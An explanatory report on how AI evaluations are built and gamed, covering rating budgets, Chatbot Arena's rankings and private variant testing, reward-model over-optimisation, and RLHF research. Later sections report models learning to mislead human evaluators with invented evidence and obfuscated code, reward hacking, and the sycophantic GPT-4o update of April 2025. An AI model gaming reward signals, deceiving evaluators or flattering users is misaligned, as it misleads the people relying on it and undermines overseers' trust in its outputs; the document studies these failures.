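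The remedies take fairly little effort. Developers can add a "maybe" option to a task, with a clear rule for when to use it. Where forced-choice labels already exist, they can collect both kinds of rating for a small subset and use them to estimate how people resolve ambiguous cases. In the simulations, 100 such paired ratings worked almost as well as complete information.

### Dividing a rating budget between items and raters

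Even with well-designed questions, researchers have to decide how many people should rate each item. With 1,000 ratings, they can get one rating on each of 1,000 comments or 50 on each of 20. Most use one to five raters per item, according to Korn and Welty's *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026). Korn, Welty and two colleagues at the Rochester Institute of Technology tested this practice in a simulation, and *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full.

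Their simulator generates human ratings together with the responses of two imaginary models, A and B, where B is worse than A by a known amount. It then tests whether the ratings reveal the difference at the usual threshold of statistical significance, a p-value of 0.05. Pandita and colleagues tried total budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with between 1 and 500 ratings per item. To make the simulated disagreement realistic, they fitted it to five datasets:

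- Toxicity, with 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters
- DICES, with 350 chatbot conversations that 123 raters labelled for safety
- D3code, with 4,554 items that 4,309 raters from 21 countries labelled for offensiveness
- JobsQ1 and JobsQ3, which are two questions about the same 2,000 job-related tweets, with five raters per tweet

The best split depended mainly on the measure of performance. Accuracy is how often a model's label matches the most common human label, while total variation is the distance between the model's full distribution of answers and the human one. If 60% of people call a comment toxic and a model does so in 90% of its runs, the model is right by accuracy, but the total variation is 0.3. The table gives the smallest budget that revealed the difference between A and B under one setting of the simulator, and the number of ratings per item that gave the lowest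 p-value at that budget.

| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: ratings per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| JobsQ1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| JobsQ3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

When models are compared on accuracy, rating a new comment usually helps more than rating an old one again. Extra ratings per comment can even hide the difference between the better model, A, and the worse one, B. As responses accumulate, B's most common answer also comes to match the most common human answer, so B's accuracy approaches A's. In one set of simulations with 2,500 ratings, A had the higher accuracy 86% of the time with one rating per item, but only 23% of the time with 250 ratings on each of ten items.

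Total variation needs more raters because it depends on how raters split on each item. If 60% of people find a comment toxic, five raters estimate that share with a standard error of 22 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a model that predicts 60% from one that predicts 75%. With 100 raters, the standard error is 5 points. An earlier study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), also found that up to 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than fewer responses per item at the same total cost.

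Pandita and colleagues conclude that 1,000 ratings or fewer can be enough on at least one measure for every dataset, nearly always with more than ten ratings per item. That is good evidence against using three to five raters by default when the range of opinion matters, but it needs qualifying as a general rule because the figure of ten comes from p-values. When they looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead, the best number of ratings per item for total variation was between one and eight on all five datasets.

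Some of the winning designs also seem ill-suited to real tests because they cover so few items. With 240 ratings per item, 250 ratings cover one tweet, and with 120 per item, 1,000 ratings cover about eight comments. Such a design can succeed in a simulation where B is worse by a set amount, but real models tend to fail on particular kinds of comment, such as sarcasm or dialect, and a sample of eight could easily include none of these. Pandita and colleagues say they tried only one way of making B worse and have not tested their recommendations on newly collected ratings.

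The simulation may also underestimate how many ratings are needed. A rater who is strict about one comment is likely to be strict about the next, so 50 ratings from one person contain less information than 50 from different people. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for raters' behaviour across items, both the total number of ratings needed and the best number of raters per item rose. For one error measure on DICES, the best number of raters per item went from 40 to 100.

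### One truth or a distribution of judgements

These technical choices reflect a disagreement about what a label is for. Majority voting and Dawid–Skene both rest on the view that every comment is either toxic or not, and that disagreement among raters is error around that truth. Another view, which some researchers call perspectivism, is that the distribution of judgements is the thing to measure, and that a single label discards most of it. Korn and Welty hold this view for subjective matters such as harmful intent, and add that even where one truth exists, it may be impossible to measure.

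The case for a single correct label is strongest when a company has written a detailed policy. If the policy bans threats of violence, a rater's job is to recognise a threat, and a rater who thinks threats are acceptable is applying the wrong rule. The company has to either keep or remove each comment, even when raters are split. Raw ratings also include many misclicks, which don't reflect anyone's view.

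A company that has to decide what to remove can still measure the distribution of ratings first and then choose a cut-off. For instance, it could remove anything that at least half of its users consider toxic, or at least a fifth if the users are children. As Guerdan and colleagues point out, the cut-off is a policy choice, and a majority vote implicitly sets it at half. For offensiveness, where careful people disagree even under clear instructions, the distribution seems the better target, provided that someone has first removed as much carelessness and ambiguity as possible.

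What convergence means depends on whether each item has one correct label. If it does, scores converge when the probability that the combined label is correct approaches 100% as ratings accumulate. This happens if raters do better than chance and make independent errors, and persistent disagreement suggests a problem. The policy's writers could rule on items to provide a reference measure.

If the target is the distribution of opinion, scores converge when the share of raters choosing each label approaches the share in the population the label is meant to represent. Agreement between raters can remain low even after the scores converge. If 60% of the public considers a comment toxic and 40% does not, an AI judge that calls it toxic on every run matches the majority but overstates the toxic share by 40 percentage points.

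On this view too, the choice of raters can leave a shared bias in the scores. If a company recruits all its raters from one group, extra ratings will bring the average closer to that group's opinion, even if the wider public disagrees. A broad sample can also be unsuitable. If nearly all of a website's readers live in one of D3code's 21 countries, the site would need many raters from that country, because an average over all 21 could converge on a share that doesn't match its readers' views.

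## Chatbot Arena: what millions of public votes measure

Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, lets anyone ask chatbots anything and judge the answers by any standard they like, whereas companies recruit and instruct the raters who label toxic comments. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in April 2023, and by August 2024 its public log contained 1.8 million votes.

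A visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models, side by side. They can continue the conversation for as many turns as they want before voting that A is better, B is better, the two tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose comparisons over scores in *Chatbot Arena* because it is difficult to get a large public to use the same grading scale.

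Developers and buyers read the leaderboard as a ranking of how good the models are, so true quality here means the judgement a visitor would reach after checking the facts and trying the answer out. If the aim were only to learn which answers visitors like, every honest vote would be correct.

### From votes to ratings

Arena gives each model one rating using the Bradley–Terry model, a method for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. On Arena's scale,

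P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B)/400))

For a 100-point lead, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56 and 1/1.56 is 0.64, so the leading model should win 64% of votes, or 1.78 votes for each one it loses. Each further 100 points multiplies these odds by 1.78. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C at odds of 3.16 to 1, or 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two directly. Arena's software looks for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable.

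More votes make the ratings more precise. Suppose a new model wins half its votes against an opponent with a known rating. Near an even split, one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 rating points, which gives these margins:

| Votes | Standard error of the win rate | 95% interval for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | ±68 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | ±22 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | ±7 |

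The calculation assumes that votes are independent. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) makes the same assumption and calls its estimates a best case, although it found negligible correlations between votes for pairs of models with plenty of data.

The intervals narrow around what Chiang and colleagues call a model's "true score", which is the rating that would best fit the voting public's choices. Any bias that voters share is part of that score, much as the critics' shared errors were part of Edgeworth's true mark. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, add that this kind of rating converges on a true value only when one exists, which is doubtful if the voters or their prompts keep changing.

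The gap between two models on the leaderboard depends heavily on the mix of prompts that visitors submit. Chiang and colleagues had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming a game in Python, but only 53% of those on film recommendations. These win rates correspond to leads of nearly 600 points and about 20 points on the rating scale, though 30 prompts per topic give only rough estimates.

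The mix of prompts has shifted. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that English fell from over 80% of prompts in April 2023 to nearly 50% by January 2025, while Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A model that Arena has retired keeps its rating from the old mix. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through, just as the tasks changed, reordered the ranking. Of 243 public models, Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had, without any notice, almost stopped appearing in battles, while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

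Giving each model a single rating is also a simplification. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that when two models are closely related, the stronger one wins more often than their ratings imply. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Direct contests are therefore a better guide than ratings for a developer deciding whether a new version beats the old one. The problem is minor for the leaderboard as a whole, because correcting it barely changed the order.

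### How well the votes match informed judgement

Chiang and colleagues checked the votes by asking Berkeley graduate students, as experts, to judge 160 randomly chosen battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models, Llama-2-13b and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The students did not know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking facts with a search engine. Visitors agreed with individual experts in 73% to 83% of battles. The experts agreed with each other in 90% of the battles against Llama and 79% of those against GPT-3.5.

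This is weaker support than it looks, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of these battles whoever judged them. If two people had picked it as often as the visitors and experts did, but without reading either answer, they would have agreed 67% to 75% of the time. That range assumes every verdict was a win or a loss, and it would be lower if ties counted as a separate verdict. The test also provides little evidence about closely matched models, the ones people most want the leaderboard to separate.

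GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama 81% of the time according to visitors, but 87% and 89% of the time according to the two experts. Against GPT-3.5, the figures were 76%, 83% and 89%. Visitors picked the right winner overall but understated its lead by roughly 65 to 165 rating points. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the extra disagreement to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

Careless clicking alone would produce some of this shortfall. If 15% of visitors vote at random, a true win rate of 90% comes out as 84%, however many votes Arena collects. Random votes pull every pair's win rate towards 50% instead of averaging out as they do in a mean score, but they usually leave the ranking unchanged. Overlooked factual errors are a more serious problem because they benefit models that write fluently but get facts wrong. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji) reports an experiment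 in which crowd workers, experts and language models compared deliberately flawed answers. Their ratings favoured answers with factual errors over ones that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. These were not Arena votes, but nothing in Arena's interface would prevent voters from making the same mistake.

There is better evidence that voters' choices of winner are stable. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. Among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. But the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

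Voters had apparently raised their standards as better models appeared. Chen and colleagues tracked individual voters by network address and found that the rise also occurred within them. It remained after controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. The rise was similar enough across models that they could estimate it from other pairs and subtract it, which cut the average model's trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. This supports asking voters for comparisons, because the preference between two fixed models held steady even though the meaning of an absolute mark changed between 2023 and 2024.

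### Length and formatting

By mid-2024, some small models ranked higher than many users thought they deserved. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) tested whether presentation was responsible. It added four features of each pair of answers to the Bradley–Terry regression: the differences in length and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The regression then estimates how much each feature affects votes, along with each model's strength.

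They measured the difference in length between two answers relative to their combined length, as (length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B). A difference of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20.

Suppose A leads B by 30 points in the plain ranking and usually writes answers twice as long. If the regression estimate for doubling an answer's length is 40 points between otherwise equal models, B leads by 10 after the correction. On the real leaderboard, the correction moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B substantially. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. Length had a far larger effect than formatting.

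Arena calls this correction style control. It shows that presentation and votes are correlated, but not how much of the correlation is due to bias. A worked solution to a maths problem is longer than a bare answer and may well be better, as Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge. In such cases the correction removes credit for real quality, as it did with the summaries that Xu and colleagues tested. Measuring the bias would require showing visitors long and short versions of the same content. Arena has since extended the method to an answer's emotional tone, with the same limitation.

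### Private variants and the best of several scores

Companies can also choose what they submit. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, the leaderboard ranked a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", above GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In a statement reproduced by Simon Willison (2025), the site's operators described that version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, added the released version to the site and changed their rules. The votes may have fairly reflected people's opinions of the experimental model, but they were poor evidence about the released one.

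Later that month, Singh and colleagues reported that a handful of companies had been testing many variants in private. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They found 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, but none from academic labs. A company could see how each variant scored, release one and withhold the other results.

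Publishing only the best score inflates it even if the variants are identical. Suppose a company submits three copies of a model whose true rating is 1200 and collects 1,000 votes on each. The standard error is about 11 points, so the copies might score 1190, 1203 and 1214. The company publishes 1214, although the model is no better than before and every vote was honest. The expected inflation grows with the number of copies and shrinks with the number of votes:

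| Identical copies tested | Inflation with 1,000 votes each | Inflation with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +6 | +4 |
| 10 | +17 | +10 |
| 27 | +22 | +13 |
| 50 | +25 | +14 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores were not evidence of a real difference. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that publishes the higher score still gains from luck.

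The two sides also disagreed about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues describe their simulation's result inconsistently, giving about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena estimated 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the figure in the table. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, attributes much of the difference to the assumption that the simulated variants differed in actual strength, so picking the best one selected for strength as well as luck.

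Arena is right that fresh votes correct for luck in selecting a variant. If 2,000 new votes join the 1,000 that decided the selection, an inflation of 22 points falls to about 7, and it keeps falling as more votes arrive. Arena also argues that a benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is a good defence if the standard is voters' preferences, but if it is informed judgement, the reason the chosen variant won matters too. A company that tests 27 variants may find one that is more helpful, or one whose mistakes visitors tend to miss and whose formatting they enjoy. Fresh votes would confirm either choice, because the new voters would probably share the old voters' tastes.

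Access to Arena's prompts may help companies cater to those tastes. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models together. To test the effect of this data, they trained three versions of a small model on data mixtures with 0%, 30% and 70% from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, the win rate against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

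Arena replied that an AI judge had scored ArenaHard, so the experiment could not show a gain in human votes. The MMLU result also calls for caution, because a real improvement in explaining or writing would hardly change the score. The experiment shows that a model can improve a lot on Arena-style prompts without any gain in knowledge, but not whether the improved answers would have been more useful to anyone.

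### What hiding the model's name removes

Arena hides model names because reputation affects ratings. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* measured this effect in 162 people, each of whom worked with one of six GPT or Claude models. Before starting, they saw a page with a model's name, release year and capability scores. The page described the model they were actually using for a third of participants, a stronger model from the same family for another third, and a weaker one for the rest. Everyone then made an image, wrote a message to a recruiter and invented humorous acronyms.

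Before the tasks, people who had seen the flattering page rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had seen the unflattering one. Using the model narrowed the gap but did not close it. Changes in people's impressions were associated with whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it. The quality of their finished work did not predict those changes.

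GPT-5 scored each finished piece against a rubric three times, and three volunteers rated a sample as a check. Work made with stronger models scored higher, while how the model was described had no significant effect. But GPT-5's scores agreed with the volunteers' much better for work made with Claude models (a correlation of 0.48) than for work made with GPT models (0.18). Measurement error weakens correlations, so it may partly explain why the study found no link between quality and impressions.

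Arena's visitors compare two answers before learning either model's name, whereas the study's participants gave overall impressions of one model whose supposed name they knew. The study's conclusion that public leaderboards partly measure "expectation management" is therefore too strong when applied to Arena. The results also give Arena some support, because the study used Arena's rankings as part of its evidence for which models were stronger, and people produced better work with the higher-ranked ones. But the gaps between models were large, such as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, so this doesn't show that a 20-point lead reflects a real difference in quality.

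Hiding model names removes the direct effect of reputation only if voters can't guess which model wrote each answer. Arena filters out conversations that mention a model or company by name, but regular visitors may still recognise a model by its usual phrasing or layout. Anyone who can identify a model can also deliberately vote for it, so an open poll always needs protection against manipulation. Anonymity also doesn't change a preference for long answers or help voters notice a wrong date they haven't checked.

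### Arena's current rules and standing

Arena became a company in April 2025, and investors valued it at about $1.7 billion in January 2026. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* for October 2026 lists models added to separate leaderboards for text, web development, images and agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). Developers still use the rankings to advertise their models, and some prediction-market contracts settle based on them.

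Arena still uses the Bradley–Terry rating method, with an extension for style, and has published the code. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the April 2026 version of its policy, limits the leaderboard to generally available models and commits Arena to releasing part of the voting data. Outsiders can use the code and the released data to check much of the rating calculations.

Arena still allows private testing, under clearer rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company may test several variants under anonymous labels, and each normally collects at least 1,000 votes unless the company withdraws it. If the company releases a tested model, its score is preliminary until it receives enough fresh votes, which corrects most of the inflation from luck. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private score and to cap the number of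 variants at, for example, three at a time. Arena still sends private results only to the company that submitted the model, so the public cannot see how many variants scored lower than the one on the leaderboard.

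## Training on evaluators' scores: reward-model experiments and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company that tests many variants on Arena and releases the most popular one is selecting for voters' tastes. Training on scores selects among individual answers in the same way, many thousands of times. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a reward model to predict those choices and give each answer a score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard step in making a chatbot.

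Training can turn a small error in the scores into a large one. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to answers that are correct, but also to answers that cite a source, whether or not the source exists. If the starting model invents a source in one answer out of 200, this error hardly affects the average score. But training makes any high-scoring behaviour more common, and inventing a source is easier than solving a hard problem. After enough training, most answers might cite sources that don't exist. The reward model would then be wrong about most of the answers it scores, even though it would still be accurate on the original ones.

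This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Developers need to know how far they can raise a score before the outputs start to get worse.

### How true reward rises and falls

Using human ratings to track the true quality of a model's outputs throughout training would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model, and defined true quality as its score. The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the gold model's scores for its outputs.

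They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, the language model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the small reward model selects the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, making it more likely to produce the kind of answer that scored well.

To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model:

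KL = average of log(probability of the answer after optimisation / probability before)

The average is over the answers that the optimised model gives. If it gives each of them ten times as often as the starting model did, the KL divergence is log 10, or 2.3. For best-of-*n* selection it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Gao and colleagues write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, and found that these curves fitted the gold score well:

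best-of-*n* selection: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

The coefficient α describes how much the model gains from early optimisation, and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes the gain. The starting model's average gold score is 0, and the unit is one standard deviation of gold scores. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the first curve gives these values:

| Answers per prompt (*n*) | *d* | Gold score of the chosen answer |
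|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 5 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β = 2.5, and at *d* = α/β = 5 the chosen answer is no better than a random one. The small reward model's score for the chosen answers keeps rising as *d* increases, so the answers would appear to keep improving to a developer who watched only that score.

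Nobody would reach the collapse in this example, because it would take 200 billion answers to each prompt. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the second curve peaks at *d* = 2.7 with a gold score of 1.36 and returns to zero at *d* = 7.4. The values of *d* aren't comparable between the methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement.

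Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve after seeing data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it up to *n* = 60,000. The prediction held, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so the gold score began to fall later. More labels also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Surprisingly, a larger language model did not exploit the reward model more. Gold scores for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

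Random error in the reward model can't explain the decline alone. Suppose the reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Answers that the reward model scores 3 points above its mean will then have gold scores averaging 1.5 points above the gold mean, and answers it scores 6 points above will average 3 points above. The gains are half what the reward model predicts, but they never reverse. For the gold score to fall, the reward model has to make systematic mistakes on unusual answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps.

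These curves measure only part of the gap between scores and true quality. They show how far a reward model's scores depart from those of the judge that labelled its data, and the experiment treats that judge as infallible. Human raters have biases, and a reward model that copied their judgments perfectly would pass those biases on to the language model. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

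### Later tests of the curves

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices, an approach called direct alignment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also lead to over-optimisation. The curve used to describe over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. But the study used GPT-4's preferences as its measure of true quality, so a bias that GPT-4 shared with the training data would have counted as quality. Adding a length correction to the training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

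In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak gold score depends on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, a question Gao and colleagues had left open. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They then used the reward models to select the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gold score grew roughly as √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons.

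This growth is very slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the cost of labelling by 500 but raises √(log *M*) by only 40%. The exact formula is less certain than the fact that growth is slow. For the smallest reward model, √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak and log *M* explained 99.0%, compared with 57% for a straight line.

Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit of this form mathematically for a simplified case in which answers' qualities are independent draws from a bell curve. The overall pattern did not change when they added enough noise to make about a third of the labels wrong. But all the labels still came from a model, and the researchers leave a test with human preferences to future work.

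### People as the judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested human evaluators on two tasks where true quality means correctness. In the first, a model answered a question about a long story from the QuALITY dataset by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem from APPS, a set of coding challenges with an average of 34 automated tests each.

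The question-answering model was trained against two reward models, one built from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study usually checked code with a couple of simple tests.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired online and ten students who knew Python. They had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training. The table shows the changes in approval (the share of outputs they judged correct) and in their errors.

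| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after training. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained models had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to write tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, the outputs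 improved and people accepted far fewer of the wrong ones.

### The failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since raised a serious objection to this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They re-ran part of the experiment and read its code. Their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of answers. The code had cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to a few hundred tokens each. GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

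Chandna and colleagues then fixed these problems and repeated the training against the Arena-based reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the story.

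Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that shortened inputs are common outside the richest laboratories, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. This is reasonable to study, but they had presented the experiment as a test of standard practice and had not mentioned either restriction. A developer who wants correct answers about a story would normally let the model read it.

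The original finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training still holds, but the critique makes it doubtful how often ordinary training has this effect. Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. They found that the programming experiment also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be surprised if this explained most of the effect there. Together, the two studies suggest that a model learns to persuade when nothing in its training rewards being right, and that giving the evaluator the facts can change the outcome.

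In a related experiment, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, which the paper gives as a 48% increase. Misleading language also became more common on a benchmark called Marketplace, with increases in empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

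Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' approval has already misled people. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained, tested and withdrew the update.

OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

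Changing the weights of the reward signals can change which answer scores higher, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and predicted thumbs-up has the rest, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.64 to 0.58. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.58, even though the individual scores are unchanged.

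Before release, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results from users.

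OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

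OpenAI's launch evaluations included no test for sycophancy, even though its published guidelines told the model not to be sycophantic, and it had not asked its expert testers to look for it. The A/B tests couldn't make up for this, because they relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had been used in training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a test based on those ratings. OpenAI's account also mentions no measure of what happened to users afterwards, such as whether they regretted acting on the model's advice. The testers' unease was the only warning that didn't depend on users' approval, and OpenAI had no agreed way to weigh it against the quantitative results.

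In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about RLHF, attributes the episode partly to ordinary over-optimisation. He also quotes John Schulman, one of the researchers behind the 2022 curves, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. This seems plausible, because someone who has just explained their side of an argument is poorly placed to judge whether the reply is fair.

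The GPT-4o update is weaker evidence about causes than about testing, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures for how much each one contributed. Lambert also suggests that the new model may have been better for most tasks and failed mainly in personal conversations and debates. If so, a higher average score across all conversations could have reflected a real improvement even though the model did harm in some of them.

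### Do users prefer sycophantic answers?

Two controlled experiments have since found that people rate sycophantic answers more highly. In both experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants considered personal conflicts and rated a sycophantic model's responses 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's. One experiment used hypothetical situations and the other used live conversations. The effect held across different situations and kinds of people.

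*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. The people who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it had given the most useful advice. They seem to have known that they were choosing it for how well they felt understood rather than for its advice. A thumbs-up records a user's preference without the reason, so a developer could easily mistake it for a judgment that the response was useful.

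Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and with no such instructions as a baseline. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the objective version answered correctly 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

Then 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions, and another 198 used one to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the baseline. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. People may penalize disagreement more than they reward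 extra flattery. Each study had only about 50 people per version, though, so it could have missed a modest preference for flattery.

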